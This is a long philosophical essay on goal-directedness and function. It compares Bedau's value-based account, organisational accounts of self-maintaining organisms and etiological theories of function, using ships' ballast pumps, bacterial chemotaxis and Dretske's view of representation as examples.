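Valuing a thing seems to give it less of a purpose than designing or using it does. A sailor's granddaughter may treasure his broken tilt dial without having any use for it. But the philosopher Mark Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) that value is what accounts like Nagel's leave out. He begins with a large class of things that settle into some state, which includes Jonas's clock and the marble in the bowl. The marble passes Nagel's tests of plasticity and persistence, although hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

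Bedau considers six conditions that might exclude the marble, and he thinks each one fails. The simplest is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ordinary pendulum, but not one hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. Requiring two independent forces to bring the system back doesn't work either, because a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two, and nobody would say that adding a magnet gives a pendulum a goal.

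Requiring the two forces to work together would exclude Bedau's favourite example of a real goal-directed system. In a simplified account he takes from Nagel, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, which keeps the concentration of water at about 90 per cent. The kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the blood, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones is no better, because in a system that works they balance each other, as the pumps and the crane do.

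Nagel finally answered that the balance has to come from how the system is put together and not only from the laws of nature, which is why disconnecting a steam engine's governor destroys the balance. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl or slicing off its sides dismantles the marble's system too. However, the cases do not seem quite parallel. A disconnected governor is still a governor, and its weights can still swing in and out. Without the sides of the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back, so there is no restoring force for the disturbance to be independent of.

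The last condition is that the connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from another pendulum, over an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the rubber band's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes are now remote and complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal.

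This is persuasive against treating complexity as a mark of goals, but none of the six conditions requires a part that compares a signal with a reference value, and the elaborate pendulum has none. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on internal mechanisms such as negative feedback face similar conclusions, and he cites a more general argument published elsewhere. But in this paper he tests only conditions on how a system's forces and variables are related. His argument therefore counts more heavily against Nagel than against someone who looks for the setting in the control box.

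### What value adds

Bedau thinks that a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl lacks a goal because its return does nobody any good. To test this, he considers two uses for the same marble and bowl. In one, an imaginary creature has them inside its body as a balance organ. In the other, people set the bowl on a flat surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves as before, but now it has a function and is part of something with a goal. The organ contributes to the creature's goal of keeping its balance, and the instrument contributes to the people's goal of measuring stability.

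A marble that people use to reach their goals is an instrument similar to the passive dial. Bedau identifies the goal-directed system as the people who use the marble. He says the marble's own movements have a goal-directed quality only because they contribute to the goals of this larger system. This fits Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one, since the marble only serves the purpose of the people using it.

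Bedau uses "good for" to mean more than "keeps in existence". Water is good for a plant only if the plant has interests of its own, these do not depend on how much anybody else values the plant, and water promotes them. The plant does not need a mind for this. The whirlpool over a bath's plughole also needs a steady supply of water, but the water is not good for it because the whirlpool has no interests. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would take a theory of value, which he does not supply. Tugby also sets aside the evaluative part of teleology because it raises difficult questions about value. On Bedau's definition, the pumps' working is good for the crew, but electricity is not good for the pumps because they have no interests of their own.

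Bedau and Jonas still disagree about machines. Bedau counts a steam engine with a governor as genuinely goal-directed, and the benefit he cites is to the people who use the engine. For Jonas, that benefit would show only that the engine serves its users' purposes.

One objection is that the marble gains a goal-directed role because it becomes part of a larger, more complicated system, rather than because of value. Bedau answers that a marble-like part of a lifeless solar system, with all its moons and rings, would have no such role. But the comparison is unfair because the solar system lacks both value and the ability to sense something and act on it, which the creature and the people with the bowl have. A better test would be a system that senses and makes corrections without benefiting anyone.

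### The paperweight and the ownerless torpedo

A thing can be useful without correcting anything. A paperweight does its job by being heavy, but however much its owner values it, it will not gather up the papers if a gust scatters them. Being valuable to a user is therefore not enough to make a thing's behaviour goal-directed. Bedau accepts this, since he offers value only as a necessary condition.

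Suppose a torpedo is still running after the navy that launched it has ceased to exist. Nobody alive knows about it or would gain anything if it hit a ship. When a freighter comes within range, the torpedo turns towards it, then turns again when the freighter changes course. Its behaviour is goal-directed by every test that feedback theorists proposed, and it is dangerous to the freighter even though it has no owner.

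Bedau answers in a note that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. The people who built the torpedo intended it to sink ships, so it still counts as goal-directed. Their intention explains why the torpedo exists and what it was for, but it makes no difference to how the rudder moves now. If the builders had been trying to make a harmless practice torpedo and had wired it wrongly, the same sensor and rudder would carry it to the same freighter.

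The faulty pumps are a more ordinary example. Bedau would say that their goal is still to keep the ship upright. He even objects to accounts like Nagel's because they give defective systems the wrong goal. An engineer repairing the pumps needs to know what they are for, but no one can predict from the crew's intentions where the ship will settle.

A thing can gain a function without gaining a goal. When an officer picks up a stone on the beach and puts it on her charts, the stone acquires a function although nothing about it has changed. To give it goal-directed behaviour, somebody would have to build something into it, as the shipyard did when it connected the tilt sensor to the pumps. Bedau remarks that becoming an instrument does not alter how the marble moves. The marble gains a function, and it contributes to a goal that its users already had.

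The instrument view is correct about the dial, which has only a function, given to it by people. It is also correct about the pumps' function, but whether the pumps have a goal as well depends on what having a goal requires. If an internal setting that steers the machine is enough, the pumps have a goal whether or not anybody benefits. If the outcome must matter to the machine, as Jonas thought, neither the pumps nor the torpedo has a goal, however useful they are.

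### Accidental usefulness

Suppose the tilt sensor's power supply warms the cupboard underneath it and keeps the charts inside dry, but nobody notices for years. On Neander's account, keeping charts dry is not a function of the power supply, because nobody intended it. It becomes one as soon as the first mate finds out and starts storing charts there for that reason. Houkes and Vermaas would also require a plan that the mate can justify and has passed on to others.

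A rival theory, which goes back to Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. If keeping charts usable is a capacity of the ship, the power supply has been contributing to it all along. Artiga objects that on this theory almost any effect might count as a function. But he also thinks a function can exist without anyone intending it. A totem pole strengthens a group's identity even if nobody in the group intends it to, and sociologists would miss this if they looked only for conscious purposes.

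Totem poles differ from the warm cupboard because people keep making them, perhaps partly because of what they do for the group, whereas nobody has made a power supply because an earlier one dried some charts. So it seems best to call the dry charts a lucky benefit until the mate begins to rely on it. On any of these theories, the heat is not goal-directed behaviour, because the supply does not get warmer if the charts become damp.

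### Changed use

Aspirin has two standard uses. People take a high dose occasionally for pain, or a low dose every day to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that the same tablet is a painkiller in one plan for using it and a blood thinner in the other. Similarly, they say that an airliner that ends up in a museum is an exhibit there and no longer an aeroplane.

A machine that corrects itself can change its function in this way while its behaviour stays the same. If a museum runs an old steam engine for visitors, the engine's function changes from driving a mill to showing people how such engines worked, but its governor still reduces the steam whenever the engine speeds up. An icebreaker's anti-heeling system is different, because when the crew starts using it to rock the ship, they also change how the controls operate the pumps.

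### Users with opposed ends

The IMO's tilt sensors serve both crews and accident investigators, whose purposes do not conflict. But an officer trying to keep a ship upright could use the dial to decide when to stop loading, while a saboteur could use the same dial to judge how much more is needed to capsize it. The dial can have both functions without contradiction as long as functions are relative to plans.

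Houkes and Vermaas discuss a real conflict over uses of the Rhine. Its proper use is industrial cooling on some stretches, where people may not swim or fish, and swimming on others, where nobody may drain industrial waste into it. If artefacts were defined only by their use plans, the same river would be different things in different places. Houkes and Vermaas find this consequence curious but don't think it refutes the definition.

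The pumps cannot accommodate opposed users so easily. If the officer sets the reference to 0 and the saboteur secretly changes it to 20, the box keeps only the last number. Suppose instead that the saboteur installs a second box, so that one box works towards 0 and the other towards 20, both with the same gain k. With the crane idle, the tilt x then changes every minute by

−k(x − 0) − k(x − 20) = −2k(x − 10)

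With k = 0.5, a ship that starts upright leans to 10 degrees in the first minute and stays there. If a wave pushes it away from 10 degrees, the pumps bring it back. Neither the officer nor the saboteur wants this, so nobody could work out where the ship will settle from either one's purposes alone.

The feedback view also has some trouble with this case. Together, the two boxes behave exactly like a single box with a setting of 10 and twice the gain, but no part of the machine stores the number 10. Someone who identifies a machine's goal with a stored setting has to say that the pumps have two goals, 0 and 20, and reach neither, while someone who goes by behaviour will say that they have one goal, 10 degrees. A defender of Jonas can avoid the choice by saying that the officer and the saboteur have purposes and the pumps have none, but this doesn't help predict what the ship will do.

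### Malfunction

Jonas's claim that a machine can only miss our goal is most convincing for malfunctions, because a machine malfunctions only relative to a standard, which people normally set. Malfunctions are still real. Baker (2009) argues in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that the standard is part of reality, not just part of our concepts. Once people have made telephones for talking over a distance, whether a particular telephone works is not a matter of opinion.

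For Baker, a malfunction is a failure to perform an intended function that it is physically possible to perform. An amulet that fails to keep off the evil eye is therefore not malfunctioning, although Artiga would say that keeping it off is the amulet's function. Houkes and Vermaas trace malfunction to the gap between proper and effective use. Because designers can make mistakes, a crew may follow the approved plan for the pumps exactly and still end up with a leaning ship.

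If someone cuts the cable between the tilt sensor and the pumps, the goal-directed behaviour stops at once, but the system keeps its function. The crew will rightly complain that it is broken, and the shipowner may have a warranty claim. Artiga notes that warranties often cover only damage that occurs in proper use. The torpedo, by contrast, keeps correcting its course even though no one is left who could complain about it.

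## The view that organisms set their own goals by maintaining themselves

Later philosophers and biologists have tried to explain goals using Jonas's contrast between an animal, which needs things, and a torpedo, which does not. They do so without assuming that an organism feels or wants anything. They hold that an organism's first goal is to keep existing, and that this goal is its own because its own activity keeps it in existence. The zebrafish and the ship with pumps right themselves by much the same physics, but on this view they differ because the fish's reflex helps preserve a body that builds and repairs the nerves and muscles that produce it.

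### Kant, Canguilhem and Jonas

Immanuel Kant compared an organism with a watch in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Each wheel in a watch is there to move the others, but no wheel makes another. A watch also cannot replace a removed part, repair itself or produce more watches. A tree can do all of these things. Its leaves feed the branches that carry them, and its seeds grow into other trees. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, "both cause and effect of itself". *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) takes this phrase as the starting point of the whole tradition.

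Kant did not believe natural science could explain how a whole determines its own parts, because he thought mechanical laws leave no room for such a cause. He still thought people have to judge organisms as if they were purposes. In *Teleology and the Organism*, Gambarotto and Nahas (2022) distinguish two ways in which biologists and philosophers have since used his idea. Some treat talk of purposes as a heuristic that helps biologists find mechanisms. Others want to make purpose a legitimate scientific concept, which Kant thought impossible.

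*From technique to normativity* (Sfara 2023) shows that the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem shared Kant's picture of the organism as a set of parts that produce and maintain one another. Descartes had explained animals as machines. In his essay *Machine and Organism*, Canguilhem argued that we have to understand life before machines, since a machine exists only because living beings built it for their own ends. He also thought that machines have narrower and more rigid purposes than organisms, whose organs can often take over from one another. When a person loses a kidney, for example, the other one grows and does more of the work, whereas if one of the ship's ballast pumps breaks down, the other may run for longer but will not grow.

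Canguilhem also held that a healthy body can change its own norms. People who move to high altitude develop more red blood cells than a doctor at sea level would consider normal, which suits the thinner air. Sfara explains that for Canguilhem, a change in what the organism does in its surroundings can change the body's fixed values, and those values do not dictate how it lives.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas explained why organisms need things. A ship's engine burns fuel but remains the same metal, whereas an animal's food becomes part of the animal. The animal's matter keeps changing while its form persists, and if this exchange stopped, the form would soon be lost. The animal therefore depends on things outside it that it may fail to get, which is why Jonas thought things can matter to it.

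Some organisms can suspend this exchange. Bacterial spores and dried tardigrades (microscopic animals) survive for years with almost no metabolism, much as a torpedo stays intact in a warehouse. But they built their protective structures while they were active, and they have to start feeding again before they can grow or repair much damage. Jonas's point about need therefore seems to hold over an organism's whole life, though not at every moment.

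### Closure of constraints

The modern version of the view is the organisational account. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) developed it to explain what the parts of organisms are for, and *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) extended it to the goals of whole organisms.

The account distinguishes processes from constraints. A process is a change in matter or energy, such as water flowing or sugar breaking down. A constraint is a structure that directs a process and stays the same during it. A pipe directs water, and an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Over a longer time the pipe rusts and the enzyme breaks down, so something has to repair or replace them.

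A set of constraints is closed if

- every constraint in the set depends on at least one of the others for its production or maintenance, and
- at least one of the others depends on it in the same way.

In a bacterium, for example, the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, and enzymes make the fatty molecules that form the membrane. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who introduced the idea of organisational closure, stressed that an organism is open to matter and energy from outside and closed only in how its parts depend on one another.

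In an ordinary machine such as a steam engine, the cylinder and piston constrain the expanding steam so that it does useful work, but none of that work goes into making cylinders and pistons. The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that an organism uses part of its work to rebuild the constraints that made the work possible. This requires only ordinary causes whose effects help sustain those causes.

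Mossio and Bich conclude that an organism's goal is to maintain the conditions of its own existence. A knife has no such goal, because it is for cutting, and cutting does not keep the knife in existence. The account explains functions in the same way. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. Making a sound is not a function of the heart, because the sound does not help maintain the body. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add that the other organs need the heart to beat at a suitable rate. A heart that beats too slowly therefore fails to meet a standard that no designer set.

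Organisms keep themselves in existence, but it is less obvious that doing so is one of their goals. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used closure to define living things, yet they held that such systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich reply that giving up talk of goals would hide how organisms differ from everything else. But a biologist could describe the difference fully by saying that organisms rebuild their own parts. Mossio and Bich also argue that an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and that these conditions are its norms. A ship must also keep water out or sink, but nobody infers from this that floating is the ship's own norm. The step from "it will cease to exist" to "it ought to do otherwise" seems to require Bedau's further claim that existing is good for the organism. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, also questions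 whether organisation alone can supply norms that do not depend on an observer.

### Rivers, flames and storms

Many things in nature help to keep themselves going. Rivers feed the sea, water evaporates from the sea to form clouds, and rain from the clouds feeds the rivers. If every such cycle has a goal, then having goals does not distinguish organisms from the water cycle.

Mossio and Bich exclude the water cycle because it does not produce its own constraints. Rivers run downhill because of the slope of the land, which the cycle does not need to produce. Rivers do carve their beds, but the water would still circulate if they didn't. Each stage of the cycle turns into the next, whereas an enzyme helps to build a membrane without turning into it.

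Flames and hurricanes are harder to exclude. The philosopher Mark Bickhard points out that a candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax that feeds it, and produces hot air that rises, drawing in fresh oxygen and carrying away waste gases. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the overall pattern of such a system helps to cause its own persistence or is only an effect of outside conditions. Mossio and Bich accepted that if the pattern does help, flames and storms have intrinsic goals too, though minimal ones. In that case, a candle flame would have a goal of its own, although a ship's ballast pumps would not.

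In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) is no longer satisfied with this answer. He finds that the original account is too permissive, because it cannot clearly rule out whirlpools, and that it explains too little of what organisms do. If an organism's only goal is to exist, it achieves that goal completely until it dies, so it can hardly make a mistake while alive. He therefore requires regulation as well as closure. A flame or a whirlpool has at most one constraint of its own, so it has no separate part that could adjust the others. Some philosophers argue that ecosystems have closure, but nobody has shown whether they could also regulate themselves.

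Regulation does more in Bich's account than exclude the flame, though critics could suspect that Bich added it only for that purpose, much as Heylighen's energy condition excludes the marble. It also lets a hungry cell act differently, and possibly wrongly, which a flame running out of wax cannot do.

### Stability and regulation

Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, distinguish regulation from what they call dynamic stability. In a stable network, a disturbance spreads through the connected parts until they settle again, and no single part is responsible for the recovery. Their example is the chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell designed by the theoretical biologist Tibor Gánti. It has three linked chemical cycles, which process food, copy a template molecule and build a membrane. Because each cycle supplies or uses up what another needs, a change in the food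 supply alters all their rates together, and the system can adjust without a special controller.

Regulation requires a part that specialises in control. This part responds to a particular condition inside or outside the cell by changing how other parts work in a way that helps maintain the cell. Its activity must also be decoupled from the processes that build the cell, so that it does not simply speed up and slow down with them. Bich and colleagues argue that complex cells need such parts because, in a large network, a correction that has to pass through many small local changes is slow and unreliable.

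The ship has something like both. The bare hull's tendency to right itself is stability, while the tilt sensor and control box are separate parts that change what the pumps do.

Cells regulate even their basic chemistry. They make only some of their proteins at any one time, and they make more ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, when it runs low. Bich quotes the biochemists Athel Cornish-Bowden and María Luz Cárdenas, who warn that an organism without such control would risk "collapsing into a mass of unregulated reactions".

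### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. The cell runs forward in a fairly straight line when the flagella turn counter-clockwise, but when they turn clockwise it tumbles on the spot and then sets off in a new direction. In chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, the cell steers by controlling when it tumbles.

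Bich and colleagues describe the mechanism, which links the receptors on the cell's surface to the motors that turn the flagella:

1. Molecules from the surroundings bind to the receptors.
2. The receptors' state affects whether a protein called CheY receives a phosphate group.
3. CheY with a phosphate group leaves the receptors and binds to FliM, a protein in the motor's switch.
4. The motor then turns clockwise, and the cell tumbles.

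When the cell swims towards more food, CheY receives fewer phosphate groups and the next tumble comes later than it does when the cell swims away. Runs towards food therefore last longer, so on average the bacterium gets closer, even though it never turns towards the food directly. A slower set of reactions adjusts the receptors' sensitivity, and in steady surroundings the cell soon tumbles at its usual rate again. This means the cell responds to whether conditions have improved or worsened over the last few seconds.

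Metabolism provides the energy for chemotaxis and builds the proteins it uses. But a change in metabolism does not switch the motor, so chemotaxis is decoupled from metabolism in the sense that regulation requires.

A cell that lacks CheY can still swim, but it rarely tumbles and is as likely to swim past food as towards it. It grows normally in a well-stirred flask with plenty of sugar, but is more likely to run short where food is patchy. Without energy, it cannot replace worn-out enzymes or maintain its membrane, and its flagella stop turning. If it finds no food in time, it dies. Failed regulation therefore harms the cell only in some surroundings, and often only after a while.

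The bacterium can also go wrong while its mechanism works perfectly. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. It follows the signal from its receptors, as the pumps follow the reading of a faulty tilt sensor, but unlike the pumps, it needs the food it finds to survive.

### The bacterium and the pumps

| | Ship with pumps | Bacterium |
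|---|---|---|
| What it senses | The angle of heel | Recent changes in the concentration of food |
| What it changes | The amount of water on each side | The time until it next tumbles |
| Where its setting comes from | An officer enters an angle | Proteins that the cell makes restore the usual tumbling rate |
| Where its parts come from | A shipyard builds them and the crew repairs them | The cell builds and replaces them |
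| What happens if control fails | The ship may lean or capsize | The cell may run out of food and lose the ability to rebuild itself |

A system that keeps a variable within a range chosen by a designer can control it in much the same way as a system that needs that range to survive. Mossio and Bich object to the feedback view for this reason. That view defines a goal as the range in which a mechanism keeps some variable, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

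The two conditions for closure have to mean that the parts rebuild one another, since protection from accidents is too common. Otherwise the pumps would seem to meet them as well. The pumps keep the ship upright, and an upright hull keeps them dry, whereas capsizing would ruin them. But the pumps do not make any of the hull. If the crew switches them off in a calm harbour, both hull and pumps will last for years, and when a part finally wears out, a fitter has to replace it. A bacterium, by contrast, begins to fall apart if its activity stops for good.

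Someone could widen the system to include the people. The ship earns money, the money pays the crew and the shipyard, and they keep the ship running. If a shipping company formed a closed loop of this kind, the pumps would have a function in it, as a heart does in a body. Even so, the goal would belong to the company, which consists largely of people who already have goals.

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson contrasts machines with organisms by where their purpose comes from. It comes from outside a hammer or an engine but from inside an organism, whose parts help to maintain the system they work in. *A Matter of Time* adopts this contrast as one sign among several, not as a test that would separate every organism from every possible machine. This caution is justified, since a machine that rebuilt its own parts could have an internal purpose by the same standard.

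Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that machines have only the purposes people impose on them, while organisms can and must define their own goals. An organism lives among countless things that might matter to it and has to pick out the ones that do. A single-celled paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, for example, but water is so thick at the paramecium's scale that the paramecium has to drill its way through, whereas the porpoise needs a streamlined body. An algorithm, by contrast, works on a problem somebody has already defined. Jaeger and colleagues think that real motivation comes only from being fragile and mortal, and that the most basic norm for an organism is to do what keeps it alive.

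This view explains well why sugar matters to a bacterium and a ship's tilt does not matter to the pumps. But it does not follow that the bacterium sets its own goals. It did not decide to need sugar or choose which chemicals its receptors would respond to. It inherited a working chemotaxis system from its parent cell.

### Where the goals come from

In the simplest version of the organisational account, an organism keeps a stable set of constraints going, and that is its only goal. Cuciniello thinks this version makes purpose scientifically respectable but covers little more than the day-to-day working of an adult body. The richer version, in which regulation sets goals and pursues them, covers far more, but it raises the question of what sets the regulation.

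The problem arises because the chemotaxis system is decoupled from the cell's metabolism, so the metabolism does not determine how the system responds. One can imagine a bacterium with the same enzymes and membrane whose receptors have the opposite effect on CheY, so that it swims away from sugar. It would eventually starve, but until then it would build and repair itself in the same way as a normal bacterium.

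A defender can answer that the reversed wiring is wrong because it makes the cell less likely to survive. That rules out the worst settings, but a bacterium could survive with many others, including some that make it search widely and some that keep it near a poor source of food. Something besides survival must therefore explain why a cell has the settings it has, and defenders of the account often point to evolution. Cuciniello argues that, in that case, regulation sets goals only "on behalf of" natural selection, and the organism's purposes are not its own in the way defenders claimed.

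Cuciniello tentatively suggests a solution. Organisms help shape their own evolution. Beavers, for instance, build dams that create the ponds to which later beavers adapt. The goals that a beaver inherits would then come from a larger system that organisms maintain over many generations, perhaps the lineage. This would keep the source of the goals within the living world. But the account was meant to explain why goals belong to the individual organism, and an individual beaver has no more influence over its ancestors' dams than the pumps have over the shipyard.

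A simpler reply is that the bacterium's settings control its flagella regardless of where those settings came from, but the officer's setting controls the pumps in the same way. Defenders of the organisational account therefore cannot base their case on organisms being the original source of their goals. They can still argue that the bacterium makes the parts that hold its settings, and that it may lose the ability to make those parts if the settings work badly. The example of chemotaxis supports this claim, which is weaker than the claim that organisms choose their own goals.

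### Growth and reproduction

The philosopher Thomas Teufel raises another objection. He argues that if a whole consists of its parts, it becomes a different whole when the parts change. The body that made new cells on Monday is not strictly the same as the body that contains them on Friday, so nothing has been both cause and effect of itself. Cuciniello answers that the constraints still depend on one another in the same way, even though the material changes. The heart still supplies the lungs with blood, and the lungs still supply the heart with oxygen.

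This works for an adult but not for a tadpole, which breaks down its own gills and tail and grows lungs and legs. If the tadpole's goal is to maintain its present organisation, it seems to be working against that goal. Bich and the philosopher Derek Skillings hold that the tadpole maintains itself at every stage and that regulation guides the change from each stage to the next. On their view, the tadpole isn't aiming to become a frog. Critics such as Laura Nuño de la Rosa and Tiago Rama think development has a different kind of goal, one that lies in the future. Nuño de la Rosa also points out that an early vertebrate embryo does not yet work as an integrated whole. Bich and Skillings reply that development only starts once the cells form such a whole, so a frog's development does not begin with the fertilised egg. That is consistent, but few biologists would describe a frog's life this way.

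Reproduction raises a similar problem. A mouse can live without ovaries, so it is hard to see what function they have on the original definition. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno responded by considering a system that spans several generations, in which parents produce offspring with the same organisation. Ovaries help to maintain this system, much as the heart helps to maintain the body.

The reply gives ovaries a function, but it does not make reproduction part of an individual's survival. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their rivers, use up their muscles to swim upstream and produce eggs or sperm, and die soon after spawning. Hormones regulate this decline, just as other hormones keep a younger fish alive. If regulation shows what an organism's goals are, a salmon's last goal is not to survive.

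### Self-sacrifice

Some organisms die for the benefit of others. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in the skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. When soil amoebas of the genus *Dictyostelium* run out of food, thousands of them crawl together into a single slug. Later, roughly a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the rest, which become spores. Cuciniello mentions the slug as a case of self-preservation, but it preserves only the amoebas that become spores.

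Defenders can say that the self-maintaining system in these cases is larger than one bee or one amoeba. That is plausible for a hive, because the workers feed the queen and build the comb, and the queen lays the eggs that become new workers. This mutual dependence, or closure, is a reason to count the hive as one system, and the reason doesn't depend on the sting. Without an independent reason like this, a defender could enlarge the system whenever an organism sacrificed itself, and no case could count against the account.

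Enlarging the system does not account for a woman who drowns while trying to save a stranger's child, because the two are not parts of anything that rebuilds itself through their actions, unless all of society counts. Instead, Barandiaran and Rama think that behaviour has norms of its own, beyond those of metabolism. A habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that support it. They say a single habit of this kind is more like a parasite than a person, but a large web of interdependent habits can form an identity that an action can fit or disrupt.

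The woman may have acted from an identity of this kind, perhaps as someone who had worked for years as a lifeguard. That seems a better description than saying she was trying to stay alive and failed. On that description, her goal did not come from her body's need to maintain itself, although she could not have had it without a living body. The identity she acted from ended when she drowned, so the rescue did not maintain that either.

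## The view that purposes come from a history of selection

On the selection view, a thing's purpose is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it is there now. Philosophers call such accounts etiological, after the Greek word for a cause. Pacific salmon use their last strength to spawn and then die, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an organism's goal is to maintain itself. The selection view can explain this, because salmon that spawn this way leave offspring that inherit the tendency. It also offers an answer to a question that was a problem for the organisational account, which is why a bacterium has the settings it has.

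### Why a thing is there

In his 1973 article "Functions", which reoriented the modern debate, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which carmakers fit because wipers remove water. A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts. By the same reasoning, the tilt dial is on the bridge because it shows heel, and a zebrafish has otoliths because they help fish to stay upright.

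Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the work of the next twenty years refined Wright's idea, though several of the people doing it denied this. Millikan (1989), for example, rejects any overlap with Wright in *In Defense of Proper Functions* and objects to his use of "because". A dial with a stuck needle does not show heel, so it cannot be on the bridge because it shows heel. The obvious repair is to say that it is there because earlier dials showed heel, but Wright refused to replace the present tense with the past. Millikan complains that he never explains how a fact about what a thing does now could cause it to be there now.

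Her own definition looks only to the past. Roughly, a thing has what she calls a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of something that had the same function, and that normally performs it by producing things of this kind.

An otolith meets the first condition, because otoliths that kept earlier fish upright helped to spread the genes that build them. A dial from a long production run meets it too, since the maker keeps copying a design that works. The first tilt dial copied nothing, but it meets the second condition. Millikan thinks that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and the inventor's intention to show heel normally performs that function by producing a dial. Her definition therefore covers the makers' purposes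 that the instrument view starts from, and treats them as products of history too.

Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a similar account of biology, on which a trait's function is the effect for which it was naturally selected. The philosopher David Buller distinguishes two etiological theories. On the stronger one, natural selection must at some point have favoured the trait over alternatives. On the weaker one, it is enough that the trait helped ancestors survive and reproduce and that their descendants inherited it. If every fish had always had the same otoliths, otoliths would have a function only on the weaker theory.

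William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, long before Darwin, so he cannot have meant anything about natural selection. Wright and Nagel used this as an objection to evolutionary definitions of function. Millikan answers that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. She thinks functions turn out to depend on a history of selection, just as water turned out to be H₂O long after people could recognize it. Neander disagrees with her about method and argues that the theory also works as an analysis of the concept. Either answer seems enough to meet the objection.

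### Failing at a function

A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that has never opened a can may still be a can opener. Millikan thinks that accounts based on what a thing can do at present get these cases wrong. On Cummins's theory, a heart's function is its contribution to some capacity of the body, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Resemblance to working hearts is not enough to give it that function, since driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. The function also cannot be what most things of the kind achieve, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

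Millikan concludes that if a thing's function is what it would do under normal conditions, then normal conditions for a mouse have to be something like those in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them to survive. The conditions matter because a mouse runs from a cat, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. If "normal" meant average for mice, someone could change what is normal for a mouse called Amos by throwing all the other mice into outer space, and his main disposition under normal conditions would then be to explode.

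In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2016) discusses an argument by the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies that historical accounts of function cannot account for malfunction. Roughly, if natural selection favoured hearts that pump, a heart that cannot pump seems to fall outside the favoured kind, and so has no function that it could fail to perform. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that historical accounts need adjusting and adds conditions for belonging to a functional kind. Some such adjustment seems possible, because a diseased heart still grew from genes that working hearts helped to spread.

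The history of tilt sensors also explains why the ship's lean is a failure when its sensor reads 3 degrees too high, even if nobody on board has noticed. But the same kind of history gives the passive dial a function as well as the pumps, even though the dial corrects nothing. Tugby argues that functions ultimately depend on the goals of systems, so a theory of functions could not replace a theory of goals.

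### Dretske on instruments and sense organs

If the dial and the otolith both have functions because of their histories, the difference between them must be in the kind of history each has. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to identify this difference. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he defines a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate the state of something else. Fuel gauges and doorbells qualify, and so does a nerve cell that fires when there is an edge in view. He thinks that describing what an animal sees or believes involves nothing more than what we already do when we describe gauges.

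Dretske asks whether what a system represents affects what happens when the system also controls something. A picture of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall, but what it shows makes no difference, because a picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well. The dial represents a heel of 4 degrees even if nobody looks at it, and in the pump version the same signal also directs the pumps.

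Indicating something is different from having the function of indicating it. When a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ringing does not indicate that anyone is pressing the button, although it is supposed to. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) quotes Dretske's explanation that people assign the doorbell this function, and that if they had wanted something else from it, its ringing might have meant something else. Dretske wanted the states of organisms to have natural functions, which do not depend on anyone's purposes.

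In his later book *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske traces natural functions to two sources, as Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*. Evolution gives the senses their inherited functions, and an individual acquires others by learning. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult has learned to believe that it is a tree. Dretske compares this learning to calibrating an instrument. The needle of a speedometer with a blank face already moves with the car's speed, and the markings make its position useful.

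On this account, people give the ship's dial its purpose of indicating heel, whereas the otolith has a similar purpose because of what otoliths did for earlier fish. The difference matters when a signal is ambiguous, as it can be when sideways acceleration disturbs either sensor. If acceleration moves the needle on a level ship, the reading is wrong, because the people who specified the instrument wanted it to show heel. But nobody specified what the otolith should indicate, so if acceleration shifts the crystals in a level fish, the signal could be a mistake about tilt or a correct indication of "tilt or acceleration".

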